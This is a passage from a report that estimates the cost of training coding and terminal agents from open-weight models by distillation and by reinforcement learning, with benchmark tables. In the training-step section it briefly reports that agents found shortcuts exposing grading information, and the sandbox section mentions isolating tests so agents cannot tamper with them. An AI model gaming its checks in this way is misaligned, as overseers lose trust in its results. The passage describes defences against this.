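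These totals cover one teacher attempt per trajectory, but each second attempt in SERA requires a first. The totals are correct if the developer trains on both attempts, but the teacher's cost doubles if they train only on second attempts, as Shen and colleagues did for their best model. That model, which scored 49.5%, used 25,224 trajectories from GLM-4.6. At $0.17 each, they cost $4,286, and the first attempts would add about $2,900. Both figures are well above the project's headline cost of $2,000, which its appendix gives as the cost of matching an earlier agent that scored 42.2%.

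### Agents for a single codebase

A company may only need an agent that works well on its own software. Shen and colleagues tested this case with three large Python projects in SWE-bench Verified: the web framework Django, the algebra library Sympy and the documentation tool Sphinx. They trained a separate model for each project, using 8,000 trajectories, of which 5,000 came from first attempts and 3,000 from second attempts with an overlap of at least 0.5.

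Dettmers reports that generating 7,000 trajectories took 19 GPU-days, or $912 at $2 per GPU-hour. Training on them at $0.056 each adds $392, for a total of $1,304. The full 8,000 trajectories would cost $1,494 at the same rates, or $734 if the teacher model were accessed through an API.

With a context of 32,000 tokens, the Django model solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, compared with 51.2% for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air. The Sympy model also led slightly, 51.1% to 48.9%, but the Sphinx model trailed, 37.1% to 43.5%. Both leads are within noise, and Shen and colleagues express low confidence that the student matches its teacher. With 64,000 tokens, the teacher led on all three projects, by eight points on Sympy.

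Specialization reduces the amount of training data needed. Even 16,000 trajectories from other codebases did not bring the student up to its teacher's level on Django. But all three projects are public, so Qwen 3-32B had probably seen their code during its original training. An agent for private code might need more trajectories, which Shen and colleagues had no way to check.

### Larger data sets

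Zeng and colleagues took a more conventional approach in June 2025. They had several commercial models attempt their 10,169 tasks, with up to 100 rounds of actions per attempt, and kept 8,209 trajectories whose patches passed every test. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on them took 12 hours on eight H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That is 96 GPU-hours, which costs $192 at $2 per GPU-hour. The fine-tuned model scored 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

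The teachers probably cost many times more. If each attempt cost $0.41, as Shen and colleagues' breakdown implies for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trajectories the team kept would have cost about $3,400. Rejected attempts and any that ran longer than 35 calls would add to that.

Together AI, a company that sells computing for AI, worked at a much larger scale in *CoderForge-Preview* (2026). It combined 51,201 tasks from the SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench collections. The teacher, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters called Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted each task four or eight times. It produced 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 passed the tests. After training on the successful trajectories, Qwen3-32B scored 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

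Together AI puts the cost of generating the data at $130,000, or $0.50 per attempt and $0.84 per successful trajectory. The teacher made 15.6 million calls, about 61 per attempt, and processed 452 billion input tokens. About 90% of those tokens were cached, and they cost $102,000, or 79% of the total. The teacher's output cost less than $6,000.

The $130,000 figure depends heavily on the price of cached text. Together AI charged half the normal input price for it. At the 90% discount Anthropic offered for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same data would have cost about $48,000.

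Together AI trained the model on 64 H100s but does not say how long the training took. At Shen and colleagues' training cost of $0.056 per trajectory, adjusted for CoderForge's longer trajectories, training would cost roughly $12,000. The data would then account for more than 90% of the total cost. A developer who downloads the published trajectories avoids the data cost.

Raoof and colleagues wanted an agent that could do more than fix Python bugs, so they trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories from a mixture of software issues, Super User questions and questions about the cryptocurrency Tezos. The resulting model scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It averaged 44.8% across seven benchmarks, which also covered medical records, finance and general research, compared with 22.8% for the starting model. SERA averaged 28.1% on the same benchmarks and scored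 9.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, barely above the starting model's 7.5%. Skill at fixing software issues evidently transfers poorly to other work, even when that work also uses the command line.

At Shen and colleagues' self-hosted price of $0.13 per attempt, generating 100,000 trajectories would cost about $13,000. Training would add $5,600 at their rate, though Raoof and colleagues' own smaller runs suggest a higher training cost. Raoof and colleagues used 160 GPU-hours on GH200s, which are closely related to the H100, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 trajectories. Scaling that to four times the parameters and ten times the data gives 6,400 GPU-hours, or $12,800. A reasonable estimate for the final run is therefore $19,000 to $26,000, before counting discarded trajectories.

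Finding the recipe cost more than that, because comparing 95 task sources at 160 GPU-hours each would take 15,200 GPU-hours, or $30,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. The teacher model also had to generate 10,000 trajectories for each source.

Raoof and colleagues also found that when the teacher attempted the same tasks more often, scores hardly changed between 31,600 and 100,000 trajectories. Scores rose again after they had a language model rewrite the 997 Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions.

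The four projects' scores in the table are only roughly comparable. SERA's score is for a context of 32,000 tokens and rises to 54.2% with 64,000. CoderForge trained with a context of 128,000 tokens, and Raoof and colleagues report the better of their results from two scaffolds.

| Source | Starting model | Teacher | Trajectories used | Run cost | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, June 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Several commercial models | 8,209 | $192 for training (calculated), at least $3,400 for data (estimated) | 38.0% |
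| Shen and colleagues, January 2026 | Qwen 3-32B | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | $4,286, or about $7,200 with first attempts (calculated) | 49.5% |
| Together AI, February 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | $130,000 for data (stated), about $12,000 for training (estimated) | 59.4% |
| Raoof and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.7, compressed | 100,000 | $19,000 to $26,000 (estimated) | 54.0% |

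### Fitting a model to its scaffold

An agent that learns from transcripts also learns the conventions of the scaffold that produced them. Shen and colleagues found that SERA did significantly worse with other scaffolds, and that even small differences in formatting could send it into loops. In Anthropic's Claude Code, it tried to call a "submit" tool that did not exist. The team had to write a program that translates between the two sets of tools. Together AI warns of the same weakness in its own data, which all came from one scaffold.

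Changing the scaffold is sometimes cheaper than training the model. Before SERA, Dettmers worked with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of SWE-bench, largely because it miscopied function names. Without any training, he raised its score to 7% by making the scaffold look up the closest real name, to 14% by having it also close tags the model left open, and to 24% with further fixes of this kind.

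Developers can also train a small add-on for each scaffold. Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) describes sets of LoRA weights that each fit the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B to one scaffold. The weights are trained by reinforcement learning inside the scaffold, so they need no teacher transcripts. According to らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), the adapter for a scaffold called Pi raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 39% to 55% and cut its average token use per task from 2,900 to 1,500. *Hugging Face推微調技術 開源模型解題率飆破六成* (林, 2026) reports a rise from 39.2% to 64.7% on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software issues.

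Later results were weaker. Burtenshaw and Younes B (2026), in *Harness Adapters for All, Now!*, trained adapters for another model, Inkling 2 Mini, in six scaffolds. *Inkling 2 Mini 하네스 어댑터 6종 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of their work, reports that all six reduced the model's output, by 14% to 45%, but that only four significantly improved accuracy, each on just one or two measures. The improvement with Pi, one of the scaffolds, appeared when the agent had an hour per task but not when it had four. This suggests that the adapter mostly saved the model time working out how to use the tools.

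The same summary gives the only price for such an adapter, about $10 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. But the full recipe takes about 48 hours on two H200 GPUs, which together rent for $10 an hour, so it would cost about $480.

Supervised fine-tuning can serve the same purpose, but it is not always simple. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* describes a developer's attempt to teach an open-weight model to use three scaffolds as well as a leading commercial model does. With the first, OpenAI's Codex CLI, the problems included malformed tool calls, poor support for local models and failures at cloud GPU providers. GPU prices do not include the hours spent on such problems.

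### Who pays for the teacher?

None of these budgets includes the cost of creating the teacher. Z.ai paid to pretrain GLM-4.5-Air and make it a capable agent, and Shen and colleagues could then use it for less than $0.04 per trajectory. A student also rarely does much better than its teacher. With a context of 32,000 tokens, GLM-4.5-Air scored 50.5% on SWE-bench Verified and its student scored 46.6%. GLM-4.6 scored 60.8%, but its student reached only 49.5%.

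The subsidy counts toward the cost of creating an agent from nothing, but not toward the cost of converting a model today, because anyone can download strong teachers without paying for their training. Free teachers can also be better than commercial ones. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and the one with the best benchmark scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the worst student. That student scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 8.6% for a student of the open-weight GLM-4.7. One possible reason is that commercial providers often hide the full reasoning that Shen and colleagues found so important.

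A stronger teacher may not be worth paying for on a small budget. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, students trained on transcripts from GLM-4.5-Air did as well as those trained on transcripts from the stronger GLM-4.6 until the data sets became large.

Someone who can download GLM-4.6 already has a better agent than SERA without any training. Fine-tuning makes sense if they want a smaller model, a specialist in private code, or an agent built on a model with abilities that existing agents lack. The last case would become important if a rule allowed developers to release only question-answering models. If such a model were more capable than any open-weight agent, every freely available teacher would be weaker than the model being trained.

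It is unclear how well copying would work if the teacher were not a better software agent than the student. If a model can learn from flawed transcripts to search before it edits and to test its changes, a weaker teacher might be enough, and the student could supply the rest of the skill itself. SERA, CoderForge and OpenThoughts-Agent do not test this, because all three used teachers that were better software agents than their starting models.

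The developer could also start with the transcripts and then switch to reinforcement learning. Raoof and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 1.0% on their 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, no better than before. After fine-tuning on a teacher's trajectories it scored 23.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 35.7%. The reinforcement learning stage took about 46 hours on 24 A100s, or 1,104 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,300 at the $1.18 per GPU-hour that Luo and colleagues paid.

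## Software and terminal agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a better agent to copy, but it takes far more attempts than fine-tuning. In 2025, two teams used it to train the same 32-billion-parameter model as a software agent. At $2 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would cost about $18,000 for one team and $9,000 for the other. More recent runs trained smaller models to work through a command line, and each probably used $3,000 to $6,000 of GPU time. Renting sandboxes for one of those runs would have added about $3,000.

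### One training step

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a typical setup, which the company built with Agentica. Each training step starts with 64 software tasks, and the current version of the model attempts each one eight times. The 512 attempts run in parallel, each in its own container. Attempts at the same task differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.

When an attempt ends, the system runs a selection of the project's tests. The attempt scores 1 if it passes all of them within five minutes and 0 otherwise, so a fix that fails one test out of ten scores the same as no fix.

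The check must also resist cheating. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which presents a system for training agents inside existing coding scaffolds, reports that agents found shortcuts exposing grading information. The system now restricts network access and hides the project's version history while the agent works.

GRPO then compares the attempts at each task. The simplest advantage is the reward minus the group's average, but the standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

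advantage = (reward − group average) / (σ + δ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.65.

Dividing by σ gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves, because σ is small in both cases. DeepSWE's developers therefore removed the division. They also compared each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other seven, which makes the estimate less noisy. With two successes in eight, a success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and a failure has 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

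Finally, the trainer updates the weights. It applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in that attempt and skips the tools' replies. The method does not distinguish the steps that led to success from pointless detours, so it reinforces both. To keep each update small, Golubev and colleagues initially removed the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond 1.3 times its previous value or lower it below 0.8 times. The new weights go to the GPUs that generate attempts, and the next training step begins.

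### Where the GPUs wait

Starting containers and running tests happens on CPUs, and the GPUs can sit idle in the meantime. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured GPU use with a simple scheduler that runs each attempt from start to finish as a single job. GPU use dropped repeatedly while the system prepared containers or computed rewards.

These delays are short on average. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), each attempt by a 7-billion-parameter agent in ordinary containers took about 252 seconds of interaction and 16 seconds of testing. Commands usually finished in 0.22 seconds, but each attempt averaged 0.83 timeouts of 60 seconds. *LEGO-RL* similarly reports that setup and testing add little time on average but occasionally take very long.

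Those rare delays matter if every attempt has to finish before training can start. Golubev and colleagues trained their model this way, so the slowest attempt determined how long each round took. They chose this design because it is simpler and ensures the model always learns from attempts by its latest version. Other systems run training and generation at the same time, so some attempts come from slightly older weights.

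GPUs also spend time on attempts from which the model learns nothing. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, and it failed every attempt at roughly 40% of them. Tasks that are too easy cause the same problem. When the team used an easier collection, the model eventually solved so many tasks on every attempt that each training step required seven times the minimum number of attempts.

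DeepSWE's developers excluded from training any attempt that ran out of context, steps or time, even if the fix passed the tests. An agent can stumble on a correct fix and then edit unrelated files, and they did not want to reward that. Golubev and colleagues warn that many overlong attempts come from an agent repeating itself, and that the agent never learns to stop if training ignores these attempts. They penalized long attempts instead.

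### DeepSWE's six-day run

DeepSWE started from Qwen3-32B, which Shen and colleagues later used for SERA. The team trained it on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of real software problems with containers to run them in. They left out tasks from projects that appear in SWE-bench Verified so that the benchmark would test the agent on unfamiliar code.

The run used 64 H100s for six days. Cao and colleagues put the total at 9,180 GPU-hours. That costs $18,360 at $2 per GPU-hour, or about $25,200 at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74. Together AI did not publish a dollar figure.

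DeepSWE's pass@1 score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% in about 200 training steps. The 42.2% is an average of 16 evaluations with a context of 64,000 tokens and up to 100 steps per task. The widely quoted 59% comes from making 16 attempts at each task and using a system that picks the best one.

The agent learned some useful habits without seeing demonstrations. It began to test unusual inputs and look for existing tests that its change might break. It also wrote about 2,000 tokens of reasoning when working out how to fix a bug, but only 100 to 200 for simple steps such as searching a file.

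At 512 attempts per step, 200 steps make 102,400 attempts, so each attempt took about 0.09 GPU-hours, or $0.18. Shen and colleagues calculated almost the same cost, $0.19, for generating one trajectory with a self-hosted teacher and training on it. Reinforcement learning cost more in total because DeepSWE needed so many attempts. Shen and colleagues estimated that matching a score of 42.2% through fine-tuning would cost about $2,000, roughly a ninth of DeepSWE's GPU bill.

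The GPU-hours also exclude the machines that ran the containers. The final run and parallel experiments together created thousands of containers at a time, which overloaded and eventually crashed the container software. The team moved the work to a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores, with about 200 cores and more than 6 terabytes of fast storage per machine.

### Halving the cost with SA-SWE-32B

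Cao and colleagues, who include members of the NovaSky team behind Sky-T1, trained the same starting model on R2E-Gym tasks in 4,601 H100-hours. That is $9,202 at $2 per GPU-hour, or about $12,600 at $2.74. The resulting agent, SA-SWE-32B, scored 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 24.4%.

Better scheduling accounts for part of the saving. The system divides each attempt into three stages: starting the container, running the agent and testing the result. Each stage has its own queue, so some attempts can use the GPUs while others start up or run their tests. GPU use stayed at around 90% during generation, and the system ran 1.55 times as fast as with the simple scheduler.

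The team also gave the agent a better search tool. The untrained model was poor at using standard search commands, so it often read files one chunk at a time and filled its context with irrelevant code. The new tool can search by code structure, match inexact names and suggest what to look for next. With only a command line, the model failed to solve as many as 50 of the 64 tasks in a training step, so it learned nothing from most of the computing in such a step. With the search tool, it succeeded more often and so had more tasks to learn from.

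SA-SWE-32B needed 125 training steps, compared with about 200 for DeepSWE. Dividing total GPU-hours by steps gives 37 per step for SA-SWE-32B and 46 for DeepSWE. Having fewer steps cut GPU-hours by about 38%, and using less compute per step cut the remainder by another 20%. The search tool may have saved more compute than the scheduler, although differences in the training settings could explain some of the gap.

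The two headline scores are not directly comparable. Cao and colleagues tested both agents in a simpler scaffold, with only a command line, a file editor and a context of 40,000 tokens. In that setup, DeepSWE scored 36.4%, almost six points below its published result. SA-SWE-32B led by three points, which is a small margin on a test with 500 tasks, but it clearly did about as well with half the GPU time. The team had also removed its search tool for the evaluation.

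Qwen3-Coder-30B, a free open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained for coding, outscored both agents, with 45.0% in the same scaffold. SA-SWE-32B's training helped only slightly with other work. On version 0.1.1 of Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 13.75% to 16.25%, or two more tasks out of 80. Its scores on web navigation and online research rose by little more than a point each.

### A larger model and a smaller one

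Golubev and colleagues, most of them at the cloud company Nebius, trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model initially scored 11.4% on SWE-bench Verified, largely because it kept writing commands in the wrong format. The team had it attempt 7,249 tasks ten times each, then fine-tuned it on 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests. This raised its score to 20.5% without a teacher model.

Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 35.7% with a context of 65,000 tokens, and to 39.0% after a second stage with 131,000 tokens and twice as many steps per attempt. The improvement was larger than DeepSWE's, but the starting agent was much weaker.

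The project used 128 H200 GPUs across 16 machines, which would cost about $6,100 a day even at $2 per GPU-hour. The team does not report how many days the run took. The run had more than 100 rounds, with 3,000 attempts per round in the first stage and 1,000 in the second, which suggests roughly 100,000 to 300,000 attempts in total. If the cost per attempt grows in proportion to the number of parameters, scaling DeepSWE's cost per attempt gives a total of $40,000 to $120,000. This is a very rough estimate because the context length and hardware also differed.

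In *RepoForge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who worked mainly at Huawei, tried the same approach on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 1,202 successful trajectories from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 5.0% to 12.7%. Then they ran 40 steps of reinforcement learning on 160 tasks that the teacher had already solved, which raised the score to 17.4%. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached only 7.8%. Raoof and colleagues also found that this model needed a teacher's examples before reinforcement learning.

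The scores above are all for a model that acts without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 17.8% in the same scaffold, slightly more than the trained agent, which makes the gain look less impressive because turning on reasoning requires no training. The trained agent led by 16.4% to 11.4% in the standard version of the scaffold, and it should be cheaper to run because it writes less. The team did not publish its GPU-hours.

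| Agent | Starting model | GPU time | GPU cost at $2 per hour | SWE-bench Verified, before and after | Evaluation setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, July 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 9,180 H100-hours | $18,360 (calculated) | 23%, then 42.2% | R2E-Gym scaffold, 64,000 tokens |
| DeepSWE, tested by Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | As above | As above | 24.4%, then 36.4% | Simple scaffold, 40,000 tokens |
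| SA-SWE-32B, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 4,601 H100-hours | $9,202 (calculated) | 24.4%, then 39.4% | Simple scaffold, 40,000 tokens |
| Golubev and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 128 H200s, days not stated | $40,000 to $120,000 (rough estimate) | 11.4%, then 39.0% | SWE-agent type of scaffold, 131,000 tokens |
| RepoForge-8B, 2025 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Not stated | – | 5.0%, then 17.4% | Modified OpenHands scaffold |

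### Terminal agents with 2 to 27 billion parameters

Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained a family of agents called Tmax to carry out tasks through a command line. Three started from Qwen 3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the largest started from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6.

The team used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 14,600 tasks, each with instructions, files and tests. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol then reviewed them and flagged 76% for tests too weak to ensure a correct solution and 11% for giving away the answer. After repairs, 13,565 tasks remained. The 9-billion-parameter agent scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark, after training on the repaired set, compared with 59.8% after training on the original one.

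Each training step used at least eight tasks with 32 attempts each, and a run lasted 500 steps. A run took one to two days on eight machines, two for training and six for generating attempts. If each machine had eight H100s, as is usual, a run used 1,536 to 3,072 GPU-hours, which would cost $3,072 to $6,144 at $2 per GPU-hour. Three quarters of that cost was for generating attempts.

Reported scores for the Tmax agents vary because the team used two versions of Terminal-Bench. For version 2.0, it ran every task in sandboxes rented from the company Daytona. For version 2.1, it ran 88 of the 89 tasks in its own sandboxes, which often installed software more slowly, causing more timeouts. Each score is the average of three trials in the team's own scaffold.

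| Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.5%, then 9.4% | 1.9%, then 5.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 16.5%, then 25.1% | 15.5%, then 24.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 21.0%, then 33.0% | 20.5%, then 29.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42.7%, then 44.9% | 43.6%, then 43.9% |

The recipe helped the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models most and barely changed the largest one. Ivison and colleagues think this is because Qwen 3.6 was already much better at such tasks. Spending a few thousand dollars can therefore improve a small or weak agent considerably but may do almost nothing for one that is already good.

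The 9-billion-parameter agent's skills transferred better than those of SA-SWE-32B. Its score rose from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified. On AIME math problems, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because it learned to use the command line for geometry. It improved by at least eight points on Terminal-Bench Lite in each of three scaffolds it had not trained in. Agents that learned from transcripts, such as SERA, had trouble with unfamiliar scaffolds.

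Two of the team's other experiments are relevant to training a model that has no better teacher. In one, Qwen 3.5 9B generated, reviewed and repaired its own training tasks. Training on these 3,100 tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 27.3%, which was most of the gain from training on the full set. Creating a task is often easier than solving it, as with a sudoku puzzle, so a model can write problems that are still useful practice for it.

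In the other experiment, the team fine-tuned the same model on a large mixture of existing agent transcripts, many from weaker teacher models. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, measured with an earlier version of the scaffold, fell from 41.9% to 31.3%. Imitating existing transcripts can evidently harm a model that is already a good agent, a problem that reinforcement learning avoids.

### A run that one person could not afford

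Dan (2025), an individual developer, built *Terminal-Bench-RL*, a complete system for training terminal agents by reinforcement learning, and announced it on the technology forum Hacker News in July 2025. It ran on anything from two A100s to 32 H100s. He described the largest setup as "~$1M worth of compute", which must mean the value of the hardware, since renting 32 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour costs $64 an hour.

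The agent that made the project popular used Qwen3-32B without further training, in a scaffold he had written with tools for planning, searching and editing. It scored 13.75% on Terminal-Bench and ranked 19th on the leaderboard, ahead of agents based on larger models. Cao and colleagues later measured the same score for the same model in the widely used OpenHands scaffold.

His longest training run used the smaller Qwen3-8B on two A100s and lasted just over 60 steps. He mainly wanted to check that the code was stable and did not expect the model to learn much. He estimated that training the 32-billion-parameter agent properly would cost £30,000 to £50,000 (roughly $40,000 to $67,000 at the time), which he could not afford.

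He does not say what he spent on the tests. On the project's GitHub page, where he goes by Danau5tin, he thanks the GPU rental company Hyperbolic for a smooth experience but does not say it lent him hardware. The remark that he could only afford testing suggests he paid for at least some of the tests himself.

His estimate for the full run seems high. The GitHub page describes 1,650 steps of 32 attempts each, or 52,800 in total, which would cost about $9,500 at DeepSWE's rate. However, with so few attempts at once, his GPUs might have been idle much of the time. He also planned to base 35% of the reward on Claude Sonnet 4's judgment of how the agent worked, and he called that model extremely expensive.

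### What the sandboxes cost

The notes in *slime coding_agent_rl* (June 2026) estimate the cost of running an example that Z.ai published for its training software. The example trains a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at once, and makes 6,400 attempts. Each attempt uses two sandboxes, one for the agent and a clean one for the tests, so that the agent cannot tamper with the tests.

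E2B, a company that rents sandboxes, charges about $0.33 an hour for one with four virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, each attempt would cost $0.05 to $0.22, depending on how long the agent takes, and the sandboxes for the whole run would cost $300 to $1,400. The GPUs would cost another $5,000 to $10,000. These figures from the notes are a forecast, since parts of the software were tested but the training was not run.

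The GPU estimate is $0.78 to $1.56 per attempt, at least four times DeepSWE's $0.18. Z.ai's example allows a long context of 96,000 tokens and spreads 64 attempts over 64 GPUs, whereas DeepSWE ran 512 attempts on the same number of GPUs. Using the GPUs more efficiently would lower their cost and make the sandboxes a larger share of the total.

Ivison and colleagues calculated that the sandboxes for one run of the 9-billion-parameter Tmax agent would cost about $3,150 on Daytona, compared with an estimated $3,072 to $6,144 for GPUs. Sandboxes cost as much for a small model as for a large one, even though generating text with the small model is cheaper. The team built its own sandbox system and used Daytona only for the version 2.0 evaluations.

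The cost of sandboxes depends heavily on their size. Golubev and colleagues requested only half a processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory for each agent, which would cost less than $0.06 an hour at E2B's prices. If each of DeepSWE's 102,400 attempts had used its full 20 minutes plus five minutes of testing, sandboxes of this size would have cost about $2,500 in total. The larger ones in the notes would have cost about $14,100, not far below the GPU bill.

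Most of that money pays for the time sandboxes spend waiting for the model. Daytona timed a bug-fixing task with 50 actions on four systems. It took 12.9 seconds on Daytona's own service, 20.1 on Kubernetes (a common system for managing containers), 30.5 on Amazon's virtual machines, and 161.5 on Amazon's container service, Fargate. Daytona has an interest in this comparison, but even at Fargate's speed, 10,000 attempts would take only 449 sandbox hours, or about $150 at $0.33 an hour. In the notes on Z.ai's example, the assumed time is 520 to 2,400 seconds per attempt, because a rented sandbox keeps running while the model decides what to do next.

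Developers who run their own sandboxes need a lot of storage. According to the RepoForge team, a typical task needs a 1.4-gigabyte disk image and another 7 gigabytes while its container runs, so 128 simultaneous attempts need almost 900 gigabytes. The team reduced the images to an average of 102 megabytes per task by removing unused software and sharing images between tasks. This and other changes made its training system about three times as fast.

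Faster sandboxes do not always speed up training. *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for large training runs, tried starting sandboxes before they were needed. Tests could begin sooner, but the idle sandboxes used more processor time, and paired runs did not show a lasting gain in training speed. Making sandboxes more reliable may help more. Ivison and colleagues found that fixing faults in their sandbox system could turn a run that collapsed after 300 steps into one that trained smoothly for 1,000.

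## Company training runs on the largest open models

Companies that sell agents often start from much larger open models than Qwen3-32B. In 2026, the coding companies Cursor and Cognition trained models with one to three trillion parameters that could already work as agents. Few companies publish what such training costs. DeepSeek and MiniMax reported that their 2025 reinforcement learning runs cost $294,000 and $534,700, respectively. Cursor's statements about its computing imply that each of its latest models cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

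### Memory and the minimum cluster

Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes a typical setup at Applied Compute, which sells training on large open models. For each parameter, the system stores a 16-bit working copy, a more precise 32-bit copy and two 16-bit running averages that help set the size of each update. That makes 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 bytes per parameter.

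The training state of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on one machine with eight H100s. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 28 terabytes. That would fill 104 of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, with no room left for the text being processed, so Feng and Bertoncini keep most of the training state in the machines' ordinary memory. Saving a copy of a training state this large takes 75 to 90 minutes on a typical shared file system unless the developer changes how the data is written.

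Generating attempts requires only the model's weights, which developers can compress. According to Feng and Bertoncini, K3 needs four B300 machines at 16 bits per parameter but runs well on two when most of its weights are stored in 4 bits. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes similar compression that lets one machine generate attempts for a model of about one terabyte. Software faults can reduce the saving. In Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground*, the training library kept a second copy of each 4-bit weight, so the model took up as much memory as an 8-bit one.

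LoRA lowers the minimum further, because the original weights stay fixed and need no running averages. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a 12-hour reinforcement learning run on K3 that used 64 GB300s, a version of the B300 sold in large racks. That is 768 GPU-hours, or about $4,600 at an assumed $6 per GPU-hour. K3's score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is suspiciously low, since Sky-T1 matched it with only 32 billion parameters, so the run may mostly have taught K3 to cope with the test's format or length limit. Although this was a math run with no tools, it shows that someone can apply reinforcement learning to one of the largest open models for thousands of dollars.

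### Active parameters and long attempts

The largest open models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 per token, so only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

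Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. Kimi K2.5 is more than 30 times as large as Qwen3-32B, but it needs roughly as much arithmetic per token because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its own.

The real saving is smaller because the experts are spread over many GPUs and tokens have to travel between them. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues) reports that the expert layers can take more than half of the training time for Cursor's models. The paper's software sends some tokens while the GPUs work on others, which made training 1.41 times as fast.

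Companies also train on longer tasks. Attempts in Cursor's recent training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with a limit of 40,000 to 131,000 in the academic runs. The GPUs hold a cache of each attempt's text while it runs, so fewer can run at once when attempts are longer. Fewer also ran at once with a larger model in Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). Four machines could run 550 attempts at once with a 35-billion-parameter model, or about 138 each. With a 397-billion-parameter model, 12 machines could run 300, or 25 each.

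The cost per attempt can also rise during training. When Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, the average number of tool calls per attempt rose from 20 to 51. In one of their runs on a Qwen model, one slow attempt took more than two hours.

### What DeepSeek and MiniMax spent

DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. Training R1-Zero, the experimental version, took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs. Training R1 took another 80 hours on the same hardware, and creating its training examples took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, for $294,000. R1 has 37 billion active parameters. Its training did not teach it to use tools over many steps.

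MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported in June 2025 that reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700, or about $2.07 per GPU-hour. That cost excludes the extra pretraining and fine-tuning that MiniMax did first. M1 has 456 billion parameters, with 46 billion active. Its training included real software problems, with tests run in sandboxes. It scored 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, using a scaffold with fixed stages.

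At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, the same GPU-hours would cost about $403,000 for R1 and $707,000 for M1. These figures are in one respect more relevant to the cost of turning a model into an agent than those for the later runs by Cursor and Cognition, because both companies started from models that were not yet agents. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes another such case, in which Prime Intellect applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the base version of GLM-4.5-Air on up to 512 H200s. A cluster that size costs about $24,600 a day at $2 per GPU-hour.

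### Bounding an undisclosed cost

Where a company gives no cost, the number of tokens allows a rough estimate. Generating attempts and training on them cost different amounts:

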